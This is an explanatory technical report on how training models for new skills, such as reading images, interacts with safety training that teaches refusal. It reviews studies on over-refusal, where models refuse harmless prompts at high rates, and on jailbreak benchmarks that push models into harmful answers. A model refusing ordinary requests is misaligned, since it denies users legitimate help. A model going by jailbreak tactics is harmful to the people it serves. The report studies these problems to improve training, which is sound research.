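# Why training for new capabilities and training for refusal can conflict, and what this means for the training schedule

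## What capability training and safety training each ask of a model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on a large body of general text, then train it further for particular uses. Some of this further training, called capability adaptation in this report, adds skills such as reading images, reasoning at length or operating software tools. Another part, safety tuning, trains the model to refuse harmful requests or avoid harmful actions.

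Most public assistants have gone through both capability training and safety training. Some researchers argue that the two change a model in different directions, so running them together produces a worse model than keeping them apart. In other experiments, combining them caused little loss. This disagreement matters when developers decide which training to run first, whether to run both in one stage, or whether to train two models and combine them.

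### Weights, losses and gradients

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies the signals passing through it. There are a great many of them: Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 501.3 billion for Beam, the company's first open model. To train a model, a developer picks a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Training moves every weight a small step the other way:

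new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

and repeats this many times on successive batches of examples. The gradient describes the loss only at the present weights, so it may point elsewhere a thousand steps later. It also reflects only the examples in the batch. Nothing in the formula protects a behaviour that the batch does not exercise.

### The stages after pretraining

Pretraining is training on general text, and post-training is the training that follows. Developers use the same few post-training methods for both skills and safety.

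In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts with finished answers and trains the model to give those answers a higher probability. The model learns refusals the same way. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. It compares the model's probabilities for both answers with those of a frozen copy of the starting model. A setting called β controls how far the model may drift from that copy, and a lower β allows more drift. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) gives 0.1 as the usual value.

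In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer can be a program that runs tests on code. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it is a second network, called the reward model or preference model, which developers train on pairs of answers that people ranked. The reward model's loss on one pair is −log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻), where *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are its scores for the preferred and rejected answers and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one.

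LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources needed for any of these methods. It freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 numbers to learn, compared with 16.8 million weights in the full matrix. Its low rank also limits the change to at most 16 directions.

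Training in stages can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data degrades what the model learned from old data. The new loss has no term for the old task, so updates can overwrite the weights that task depended on. This can happen even when the two tasks don't conflict. For example, a model trained on chemistry can lose its French or its refusals.

Current training recipes can be elaborate. For Beam, Reflection AI's team trained two models from the same pretrained weights. One went through large-scale reinforcement learning on coding, reasoning and tool use, and the other went through separate SFT and reinforcement learning on safety and alignment data. The team then used both as teachers to train a single final model, a technique called distillation.

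### One pair of prompts

Capability training rewards a model for answering a question such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, while safety training rewards it for refusing to explain how to kill a person. Both questions come from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test suite of 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 contrasting unsafe prompts, most of them made by changing a few words in the safe ones.

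Capability data consists almost entirely of questions like the one about the Python process, each with a good answer, so training on it rewards answering. It usually contains no example of the question about the person, so it rewards neither a refusal nor a harmful answer to that question. Safety data adds prompts for which the rewarded output is a refusal. Under the safety reward for Beam, a response passes if it answers a harmless request or if it refuses or redirects a harmful one, and fails if it does the reverse. Reflection AI used one harmless prompt for every five harmful ones in the safety stage.

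A model can follow this rule only if it distinguishes the two prompts, but a cruder policy, such as refusing any prompt that contains the word "kill", gets many training examples right. Röttger and colleagues found similar behavior in Meta's Llama 2 chat model. With its original system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), it fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. They attributed this to the model being oversensitive to particular words. An instruction-tuned model from Mistral fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts, but it also complied with some of the most unsafe prompts.

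### Why safety takes two measures

Judged only on the safe prompts, the Mistral model would rank far above Llama 2. But a model can get a perfect score on safe prompts by answering everything, or on unsafe prompts by refusing everything, so experiments on safety tuning need to measure two rates, both of which should be low. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

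A single refusal rate can be very misleading. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. In the text-only results, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning off refused 99.2% of the harmful requests, which looks excellent, but it also refused 87.4% of the harmless ones. InternVL3.5-8B with reasoning on refused only 76.8% of the harmful requests and 3.5% of the harmless ones.

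Signal detection theory, a set of tools from psychology, separates what these numbers mix. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests refused, *F* the share of harmless requests refused, and *z* the function that turns a share into its position on a standard bell curve. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The first quantity, *d′*, measures how well a model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The second is a threshold, and the lower it is, the more readily the model refuses any request. The rates above give a *d′* of about 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B and 2.5 for InternVL3.5-8B, so InternVL3.5-8B was much better at telling the requests apart despite its weaker refusal record.

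Response bias and discriminability (*d′*) can also change separately. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt. All 13 refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, while the effect on *d′* was smaller and varied by model. They changed only the prompts, not the weights, so this does not establish what safety tuning does. It does mean that a drop in ASR is weak evidence of better judgement unless over-refusal stays the same.

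Beam's refusal threshold seems to have moved during training. In reinforcement learning, the safety teacher's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to the SFT model, and its answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Distillation into the final model then lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised answers to harmless ones by 9.9%. The released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones.

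Evaluations need a capability score as well as the two safety rates, because neither rate shows whether the model can still do arithmetic or read a chart correctly. The capability score cannot replace the over-refusal rate, however. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) note in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that ordinary benchmark questions rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour, so a lower score on them reflects side effects such as forgetting. They measured the loss on harmless prompts that do trigger it by asking a judge model which answers it preferred, those of a safety-tuned model or those of a copy with its refusal mechanism removed. Part of the loss came from answers that complied but gave fewer usable steps or left more out, which a count of refusals would miss.

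Refusal is an even poorer guide to safety for agents, which are models that act through tools. In one task that Plaut used, the agent is told to send firefighters to a burning building, and refusing could be among the least safe responses. Tests of this kind score the harm that an agent's actions risk, whether or not it refused anything.

### Three versions of the claim

"Capability training and safety training conflict" can mean three different things.

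- Output conflict: the two datasets call for incompatible responses to the same prompt, or to prompts that no model could tell apart.
- Gradient conflict: at the present weights, a small step that lowers one loss raises the other.
- Differing changes: the two kinds of training, run separately, alter different weights or internal activations (the signals inside the network), or alter the same ones in different ways.

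Gradients can conflict even when the required outputs do not. Consider a toy model whose refusal score is the sum of two weights, one for "kill" and one for "Python process", each counted only if its term appears in the prompt. The target score is +1 for a harmful prompt about killing a person and −1 for a harmless prompt about killing a Python process. Both weights start at zero. Because both prompts contain "kill", a training step on the harmful prompt also raises the harmless prompt's score, and a step on the harmless prompt lowers the harmful prompt's score. The gradients therefore oppose each other, even though weights of +1 for "kill" and −2 for "Python process" meet both targets exactly. In this example, further training on both prompts removes the conflict.

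Gradients from two datasets can also agree when no model can meet both targets. Suppose the datasets set targets of 1 and 3 for the same prompt, and the model's output is 0. Both gradients push the output up, and they oppose each other only once it has passed 1.

A difference in how capability training and safety training change the weights is the weakest evidence that they conflict. Learning to read images and learning to refuse are different jobs, so some difference is expected. If they change separate sets of weights, the changes may simply add up, which would help anyone who wants to combine separately trained models. Gradient conflict also doesn't guarantee that the final changes differ. Two losses can share a single minimum and still have opposing gradients where training starts, in which case two separate runs may finish with the same weights.

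Each version also needs its own evidence, because a result for one does not settle the other two. A researcher can check for output conflict by reading the data, for gradient conflict by comparing gradients during a run, and for differing changes by comparing models before and after training.

### From helpful and harmless to competing objectives

The experimental history starts with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked with models and compared pairs of responses, choosing the more helpful one when working on helpfulness and the more harmful one when trying to provoke bad behaviour. The team then trained preference models, which score responses, on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data. A model trained on only one kind of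 data did significantly worse than chance on the other, so what it had learned from one dataset led it to rank more than half the pairs in the other in the wrong order.

Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data learned both, which suggests that the desired outputs were largely compatible. The conflict was smaller in larger models. Raising the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

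The problem returned during reinforcement learning. Early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores well on every harmful prompt. Their data made the problem worse because workers picked the more harmful response, which shows a model what to avoid but not what a good reply would be. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this. Dropping the harmlessness data would not have solved it, because a model trained for both goals is significantly more harmless than one trained only for helpfulness. *Constitutional AI* (2022) also draws on this comparison.

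The same experiments are evidence against a broad version of the claim. Preference models trained on summarisation along with helpfulness and harmlessness performed no worse on either, and among models first trained on code, the large ones got better at programming after RLHF. Bai and colleagues considered the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness fairly unusual and found no such conflict between safety and specialised skills. But neither test added a new skill to a model that was already safe, and much of the later trouble appears when training follows that order.

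This work also helped to establish the term alignment tax, or safety tax. On the Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara define it broadly as the extra developer time, extra computing or lost performance that comes with building an aligned system rather than an unaligned one. The EA Forum entry on the term refers to a 2020 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In experiments, the term usually means only the capability lost through safety tuning. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested models on coding problems with and without a prompt that described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant; the prompt hurt small models and helped those with 13 and 52 billion weights. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) presented RLHF as a low-tax method, and Bai and colleagues again found a tax in small models and a gain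 in large ones. The term does not cover the safety that a model loses when it gains a skill.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why finished, safety-tuned models still give harmful answers to cleverly worded prompts. Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can force a choice among these. Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety tuning does, so the model can handle some inputs on which it never learned to refuse. This second problem involves no conflict between objectives, and it could easily occur in a model that has recently learned to take images.

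Wei and colleagues argued that scale will not resolve competing objectives, because the problem is what developers optimise, and that it may widen the mismatch. This seems to conflict with the finding that larger preference models balance the two goals better. But the earlier team scored ordinary pairs of responses, while Wei and colleagues looked for the worst prompts they could construct. A model may well improve on ordinary pairs and stay weak against those prompts.

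In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's data for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The mixed models often did worse than the specialised ones. Nearly half of the neurons linked to the two goals were shared, and when the researchers copied the activity of these shared neurons from a helpful or a harmless model into a mixed one, its scores moved in opposite directions. This is good evidence that the two goals require different changes to the same parts of the network. However, all 54 models came from the small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and Bai and colleagues had found the tension strongest in small models.

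These studies examine the tension between harmlessness and helpfulness in general. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) examine the tension between harmlessness and a particular new skill. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, they describe the goals of safety tuning and vision-language adaptation (training a text-only model to also process images) as "divergent".

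## The vision-language experiments behind the claim

Lee and colleagues started with LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a text-only chat model from Meta that already refused most harmful requests. They trained it to accept images, measured how much of its safety survived, and tried two ways of restoring the lost safety. Neither fully worked, which they attributed to a conflict between training for new capabilities and training for refusal. The results are striking, but several have simpler explanations than such a conflict.

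### How the team built its models

In a vision-language model of this kind, a vision encoder turns an image into a series of vectors, and a small network called a projector converts those vectors into a form the language model can process alongside words. Lee's team followed the recipe of LLaVA v1.5, an open vision-language model. They first trained only the projector. Then they trained the projector and the whole language model on questions and answers about images, a stage called visual instruction tuning. Training can weaken the model's refusals only during this second stage, because the language model's weights stay fixed until then.

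Harmful examples in the training data could obviously cause a loss of safety, so the team filtered the data. They ran Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, on the questions and answers, and a separate classifier on the images. They removed every example that either one flagged.

The safety data was VLGuard, from *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024). Its training set has 2,000 images and about 3,000 instruction-response pairs. Each harmless image comes with one instruction the model should answer and one it should refuse. Each harmful image comes with one instruction and a response that refuses and explains why.

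The team trained the joint model once, on visual instruction data mixed with VLGuard. They trained the sequential model on the visual instruction data first, then on VLGuard alone.

The experiments used harmful text prompts from SorryBench, which mostly contains plain requests, and WildJailbreak, which draws on tactics that real users have tried against chatbots. The image tests were MM-SafetyBench; FigStep, which presents harmful instructions as pictures of text; and SIUO, which pairs images and text that are harmless separately but risky together. Llama Guard 3 classified each answer as harmful or not. Over-refusal is the share of XSTest's safe prompts that a model refused, and image accuracy is the average over three multiple-choice benchmarks. All figures below are percentages.

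| Model | Text ASR | Image ASR | Over-refusal | Image accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat 7B (text only) | 10.4 | – | 68.0 | – |
| After vision-language adaptation | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| Joint training | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| Sequential: adaptation, then safety | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |

### What adaptation damaged

Adaptation raised the attack success rate on text prompts from 10.4% to 54.4%, although the team had removed the harmful examples it could find. Zong and colleagues had found a similar effect when they retrained LLaVA v1.5 7B on cleaned data. The retrained model answered 22.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, compared with 26.5% for the original LLaVA and 9.5% for Vicuna v1.5 7B, the chat model both were built on. Harmful data therefore explains only a small part of the loss of safety.

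The image ASR of 96.2% has no earlier score to compare with, because the base model cannot take images. The model had probably never learned to refuse harmful requests presented as images. This is the mismatched generalization described in *Jailbroken*, and the natural remedy is to add image refusals to the training data.

In the LLaMA-2 runs, adaptation weakened refusals but left the average score on seven text benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and languages unchanged at 51.4%, so refusals look unusually fragile. With Vicuna, the lost refusals may have been part of broader forgetting. Zong and colleagues found that Vicuna scored 48.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, while LLaVA v1.5 7B, which was adapted from it, scored only 36.5%.

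### Joint training left text prompts exposed

Joint training almost eliminated harmful answers to image prompts while barely reducing accuracy or increasing over-refusal. It was less effective on text prompts, where the attack success rate fell only from 54.4% to 44.8%. Lee and colleagues read this as a sign that the goals of adaptation and safety tuning conflict.

Missing data could produce the same result. Every instruction in VLGuard comes with an image, so the dataset contains no refusals of text-only requests. LLaVA's instruction data includes ordinary text conversations. A model can fit this mixture quite well by refusing harmful requests that come with an image and answering everything else, including harmful requests typed as plain text.

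The sequential model complicates this explanation. It trained on the same VLGuard images, yet its text ASR was 0.7%, so refusals learned with images can carry over to text. But it also refused 73.2% of harmless prompts, so it seems to have learned to refuse very broadly, which would lower ASR on any test. The joint model's training continued to include ordinary questions with ordinary answers, which would have limited such broad refusal. A direct test would be to add text-only refusals to the joint mixture, but the team did not run one.

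The averages also hide differences between the tests. WildJailbreak accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the text average. On SorryBench, ASR was 6.5% in the base model, 26.2% after adaptation and 15.8% under joint training, so joint training recovered about half of the lost safety, compared with about a fifth on WildJailbreak. Despite the low image average, the joint model still gave harmful answers to 39.5% of the SIUO items, where neither the image nor the text looks dangerous on its own.

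Joint and sequential training differ in the proportion of safety data as well as in order. According to Zong and colleagues, VLGuard makes up about 0.3% of the data when mixed into LLaVA's second stage. In the sequential model's last stage, it made up all of the data. Any difference in results between the two schedules could therefore come from the proportion of safety data as well as the order.

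### The sequential model's missing accuracy

The sequential model's image accuracy fell from 64.3% to 42.3%, which looks as if safety tuning had wiped out a third of what the model had learned about images. Lee and colleagues suggest that it forgot part of its earlier training. The separate benchmarks give a different picture:

| Benchmark | After adaptation | After sequential safety tuning |
|---|---|---|
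| MMBench | 65.3 | 60.1 |
| SEEDBench | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| MME | 61.2 | 2.0 |

Almost all of the drop comes from MME. Its questions have two possible answers, so a model that guessed without seeing the images would get about half of them right. A score of 2% suggests that the model hardly ever gave an answer the scoring program could use.

The sequential model may have been refusing to answer. When shown a photograph of a rocky mountain beside a beach and asked how the sight might have formed, it replied only that it could not assist with the request. It may also have been writing explanations in the style of VLGuard where the test expected a short answer. The scores are not enough to distinguish these possibilities. Both are defects for a user, but they need a different fix from lost vision, because a model that still reads images correctly only has to relearn how to answer. On the other two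 benchmarks, the loss was 3 to 5 points.

### Preference training and a second base model

The team also tried DPO. LLaMA-2 Chat was a poor candidate because Meta had already trained it with RLHF, so they used Tulu-2 7B, which has the same architecture but had only been through supervised fine-tuning. They trained one version on text-only preference pairs from the SafeRLHF dataset and another on SPA-VL, whose pairs include images. Finally, they repeated most of the experiments with Vicuna v1.5 7B as the base model.

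| Model | Text ASR | Image ASR | Over-refusal | Image accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2, adapted | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 | 65.3 |
| Tulu-2, adapted, then text DPO | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 | 63.4 |
| Tulu-2, adapted, then image DPO | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 61.3 |
| Vicuna (text only) | 11.6 | – | 27.3 | – |
| Vicuna, adapted | 58.7 | 97.3 | 25.3 | 61.1 |
| Vicuna, joint | 51.1 | 8.0 | 27.8 | 60.9 |
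| Vicuna, sequential | 1.0 | 1.1 | 92.8 | 39.9 |
| Vicuna, adapted, then text DPO | 47.7 | 89.9 | 29.5 | 59.2 |
| Vicuna, adapted, then image DPO | 33.9 | 21.3 | 57.0 | 57.2 |

The DPO results fit the idea that safety data mainly protects a model against the kinds of input it covers. Training on text-only pairs lowered Tulu-2's text ASR by 24 points but its image ASR by less than 5. Training on pairs with images lowered both, but with nearly three times as much over-refusal.

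Accuracy fell less than the reported averages suggest. Text DPO changed each of the three image benchmark scores by less than a point, and their mean is about 64.9%, not the reported 63.4%. After image DPO, MMBench and SEEDBench stayed within about a point, while MME, the only benchmark that had fallen sharply in the sequential model, dropped from 63.2% to 50.2%.

The main pattern also appeared with Vicuna, including the weak text safety of the joint model and the heavy over-refusal of the sequential one. The replication is limited because all three base models belong to the Llama 2 family and have 7 billion parameters. The four figures for adapted Vicuna are also identical to those Lee and colleagues give for the released LLaVA v1.5 7B. If the adapted Vicuna row describes the released model, that model's training data had not gone through their filter.

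### Worse judgement or a higher threshold

Adaptation made LLaMA-2 Chat answer more harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones. Perhaps only its threshold for refusing had risen. Zong and colleagues report refusals on both halves of XSTest, before and after adaptation, for three pairs of models. Their figures allow a rough calculation of *d′*, which measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

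Vicuna v1.5 7B refused 90.5% of the unsafe prompts and 26.0% of the safe ones, which gives a *d′* (a measure of how well a model discriminates between the two) of 1.95. LLaVA v1.5 7B, its adapted version, refused 73.5% and 8.8%, which gives 1.98. *d′* rose from 2.28 to 2.33 for the 13B versions, and fell from 2.36 for LLaMA-2 Chat to 2.19 for MiniGPT-v2, the vision-language model built on it. In all three pairs, discrimination hardly changed, but the threshold for refusing rose.

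If vision training destroyed a model's knowledge of what is harmful, safety tuning would have to teach it again, but a fairly small correction might be enough if vision training mainly made the model more willing to answer.

The Vicuna results in the table above fit less well. Text ASR rose by 47 points while over-refusal barely changed, which looks like worse discrimination between harmful and safe prompts. But the harmful prompts were different, and many were much harder. The two teams also report different over-refusal rates on the same safe prompts. For LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, Lee and colleagues report 68.0% and Zong and colleagues 31.6%; for LLaVA v1.5 7B, they report 25.3% and 8.8% respectively. Comparisons within one team's results are therefore safer than comparisons across the two.

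### Freezing the safety layers

To find where adaptation causes damage, Lee's team drew on earlier work on text models. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) identified a small run of adjacent middle layers that are crucial for distinguishing malicious queries from normal ones. They narrowed down the layers' position by scaling weights and observing how over-refusal changed, and proposed freezing the layers during later fine-tuning so that new training could not overwrite them.

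In LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, the safety layers are layers 6 to 14. Lee and colleagues repeated vision-language adaptation with different blocks of layers frozen:

| Frozen layers | Text ASR | Image accuracy | Image ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 64.3 | 97.3 | 25.1 |
| 0–5 | 65.3 | 65.1 | 98.4 | 21.3 |
| 6–14 | 41.3 | 65.2 | 91.5 | 27.4 |
| 15–31 | 61.6 | 48.3 | 97.9 | 26.1 |

The top row of the table should describe the same adapted model as the main results, but its text ASR is 58.6% instead of 54.4%, so the table's figures are best compared only with one another. Freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered text ASR by 17 points, while freezing any other block raised it. On Vicuna, freezing the same layers lowered text ASR from 58.7% to 47.6%. This is decent evidence that changes in the middle layers cause part of the loss.

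The freezing result also counts against a strong version of the conflict claim. With the safety layers frozen, the LLaMA-2 model learned to handle images as well as it did without freezing (65.2% against 64.3%), and Vicuna lost only about a point. If learning to handle images required the changes that weaken refusal in these layers, freezing them should have hurt accuracy more. The damage to refusal looks at least partly like a side effect that training could avoid.

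The remedy is incomplete, though, as a text ASR of 41.3% is still high. Freezing a layer's weights does not keep its inputs constant, and layers 0 to 5, which feed the frozen layers, kept changing. Image ASR stayed above 90%, as one would expect if the original model's refusals were tied to text.

### What "divergent" rests on

The word "divergent" comes from a comparison of hidden states, the vectors a model computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. The team took the vector at the last position in the text, which carries information from everything before it, from two versions of a model and measured the cosine similarity between them. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

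Lee and colleagues compared the adapted LLaMA-2 model with two versions of it that had been trained further. One was the sequential model, which was safety-tuned on VLGuard, and the other was trained on WildVision-Chat-46k, a set of conversations about images. On harmful text prompts, the extra chat training left the hidden states almost unchanged, while safety tuning lowered their similarity to the adapted model's to nearly 0.7 in the higher layers. The team concluded that the two kinds of training change a model in fundamentally different ways and that their objectives are misaligned.

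The comparison measures how far each kind of training moved the hidden states from their starting point. It does not measure whether the movements oppose each other. Suppose a hidden state starts at (1, 0) and safety tuning moves it to (1, 1). The similarity between old and new is about 0.71. Now suppose capability training moves the same starting state slightly, to (1, 0.1) or to (1, −0.1). Either way the similarity is 0.995. Yet a move to (1, 0.1) goes in the same direction as safety tuning, and a move to (1, −0.1) goes directly against it. To tell them apart, one needs the cosine between the two changes:

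cos(*h*<sub>safety</sub> − *h*, *h*<sub>capability</sub> − *h*)

where *h* is the starting state and the other two are the states after each kind of training. This is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. The team did not report it.

The choice of capability training is another weakness. The model had already learned to handle images, and Lee and colleagues report that the extra conversations raised accuracy only from 64.3% to 64.4%. The average of text and image ASR even fell slightly, from 75.3% to 71.1%. Since the training had so little effect, it is not surprising that the hidden states stayed where they were.

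The original adaptation changed LLaMA-2 Chat a great deal, with similarity between the model and its adapted version falling to about 0.5 in the safety layers and around 0.2 in deeper ones. By this measure, adaptation changes a model more than safety tuning does, whereas the later comparison found the reverse. The result seems to depend at least as much on the amount of new material in the training as on whether the training is for capability or safety.

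The prompts were also all harmful, and the sequential model refuses nearly all such prompts while the chat-trained model still answers most of them. Hidden states near the end of a text are closely tied to what the model is about to write, so they are bound to differ somewhat between a model that refuses and one that answers. Harmless prompts would have been a useful control.

The cited literature does not supply the missing evidence either. Lee and colleagues cite *Jailbroken* for the claims that adaptation and safety tuning cause conflicting behaviour and that parameter updates interfere with each other in joint training. But *Jailbroken*, by Wei and colleagues, tested adversarial prompts on finished chat models and studied neither effect. The remaining evidence shows only that the changes from the two kinds of training differ, which does not establish a conflict. Lee and colleagues nevertheless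 took this difference as a reason to train separately and merge the weights.

### Safety tuning at almost no cost

Zong and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same safety data. They tried two procedures on LLaVA v1.5 and MiniGPT-v2. In mixed fine-tuning, which is joint training, they added VLGuard to the original visual instruction data and retrained the model with the original settings. In post-hoc fine-tuning, they further trained a finished vision-language model on VLGuard and 5,000 random ordinary examples from its original training data. Post-hoc fine-tuning took less than an hour on two A100 processors for LLaVA v1.5 7B.

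They also ran a version of the later training without the ordinary examples. The table gives their results for LLaVA v1.5 7B. "Harmful answered" and "harmless refused" are measured on XSTest. "Harmful with image" covers harmful instructions about harmless pictures in VLGuard's test set, and accuracy is the average of two image question sets, ScienceQA and VizWiz.

| Training | Harmful answered | Harmless refused | Harmful with image | Image accuracy |
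|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation only | 26.5 | 8.8 | 87.5 | 61.4 |
| Mixed with VLGuard | 4.0 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 62.6 |
| Then VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples | 6.0 | 19.2 | 0.9 | 62.8 |
| Then VLGuard alone | 0.0 | 58.4 | 0.5 | 61.6 |

The bottom row is essentially the sequential schedule that Lee and colleagues later used, and it produced the same problem. With VLGuard alone, the model refused 58.4% of harmless prompts. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples reduced this to 19.2%, and 5,000 text-only examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, worked equally well. Most of the sequential model's over-refusal therefore probably comes from having too few ordinary questions in the final stage, and tuning for safety last need not cause it.

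Training on VLGuard alone left accuracy almost unchanged (61.6%, compared with 61.4% before), even though the model then refused far too often. This also suggests that the sequential model's collapse on MME had little to do with a loss of visual ability.

Mixed training also made the model's refusals more discriminating. On XSTest, *d′* rose from 1.98 to 2.68 with mixed training and to 2.43 with post-hoc training with ordinary examples. The models improved without losing accuracy, which is evidence against the view that the goals are incompatible.

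Tuning still had drawbacks, hence the "almost" in the title. The share of harmless prompts refused roughly doubled, though it stayed below the original Vicuna's 26.0%. Human evaluators compared answers to harmless image questions from before and after tuning. They preferred the mixed 7B model's answers half of the time and the mixed 13B model's 42% of the time. With only 30 questions per model, the 13B model's shortfall could easily be due to chance.

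Joint training did badly on text in the later experiments, but Zong and colleagues had better results. They used AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions, and appended a phrase that pushes the model towards agreeing. Mixed training cut ASR on these prompts from 78.3% to 10.6%. In the Vicuna replication, which used the same base model and safety data, joint training cut text ASR only from 58.7% to 51.1%. The training runs were not identical, but the tests differed more: many WildJailbreak prompts disguise the request, and VLGuard contains little that resembles them. The two teams largely agree that joint training works on image prompts and reduces accuracy only slightly, but their tests of text safety were not equally demanding.

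Zong and colleagues also tried replacing VLGuard with a text-only safety dataset, while keeping the 5,000 ordinary examples. ASR on the AdvBench prompts with the added phrase fell to 8.9%, but the model still answered 85.1% of the harmful instructions about harmless pictures, and ASR on FigStep fell only from 90.4% to 87.0%. Text refusals did not teach the model to refuse with images, so it clearly matters whether the safety data covers the input type, though other factors may also contribute.

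### Later tests of the same data and of newer models

In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) retested LLaVA models tuned on VLGuard, both mixed and post-hoc. They found that the models' refusals depend partly on superficial wording, so the models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. This happens because the harmful and harmless questions in VLGuard differ in phrasing that has nothing to do with harm. The near-zero attack rates on VLGuard's own test set therefore overstate how well the models learned to judge harm, and some of their over-refusal comes from this shortcut in the data. Chen and colleagues cut unnecessary refusals by more than 84% with machine unlearning, which reduces the influence of harmful material without pairing particular questions with refusals.

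This weakens the "almost no cost" result but does little to support the conflict explanation. A dataset with more varied questions might remove the shortcut under either schedule.

Evidence from a newer model is consistent with the result from the 5,000 ordinary examples. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) applies a different safety-tuning method to Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct and adds general-task examples to preserve capability. Its main measure counts a response as a success only if it is both safe and helpful. Supplementary runs on LLaVA also showed gains on this measure. Those runs compared tuned models with untuned ones, so they don't show whether joint or sequential training would have done better.

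## Conflict between gradients

Lee and colleagues inferred a conflict from how far training had moved the hidden states of finished models. Comparing the capability and safety gradients during training is a more direct test. Teams that did this with harmless capability data mostly found that the cosine between the two gradients was close to zero on average, with larger conflicts in individual training steps and in particular parts of the network.

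### How a step on one loss changes the other

Joint training usually minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

*L* = *L*<sub>cap</sub> + ρ *L*<sub>safe</sub>

Here *L*<sub>cap</sub> is the capability loss, *L*<sub>safe</sub> is the safety loss, and ρ is a weight the developer chooses. A higher ρ puts more emphasis on safety. The gradient of the sum is *g*<sub>cap</sub> + ρ *g*<sub>safe</sub>, so every step combines the two gradients.

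The cosine between the two gradients is

cos = (*g*<sub>cap</sub> · *g*<sub>safe</sub>) / (|*g*<sub>cap</sub>| |*g*<sub>safe</sub>|)

The dot product on top multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. Dividing by the gradients' lengths leaves a number between −1 and 1. The gradients conflict if it is negative, because of what a small step then does. If training follows the safety gradient alone with step size η, the capability loss changes by about

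−η (*g*<sub>cap</sub> · *g*<sub>safe</sub>)

which is a rise when the dot product is negative. This is a first-order estimate: it ignores how the slope changes along the way, so it is less accurate for longer steps.

Suppose a model has two weights, the capability gradient is (1, 0), the safety gradient is (−0.6, 0.8) and the step size is 0.1. Both gradients have length 1, and their cosine is −0.6. A step on either loss alone lowers that loss by 0.1 and raises the other by 0.06. With ρ = 1, the summed gradient is (0.4, 0.8), and a step on it lowers both losses by 0.04. If the gradients were perpendicular, the summed step would lower each loss by 0.1, so the conflict slows progress on both goals.

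The lengths of the gradients matter as well as the angle. If the capability gradient is (2, 0) instead, the sum becomes (1.4, 0.8). The capability loss then falls by 0.28 while the safety loss rises by 0.02. In general, a step on the weighted sum raises the safety loss when

|*g*<sub>cap</sub>| > ρ |*g*<sub>safe</sub>| / |cos|

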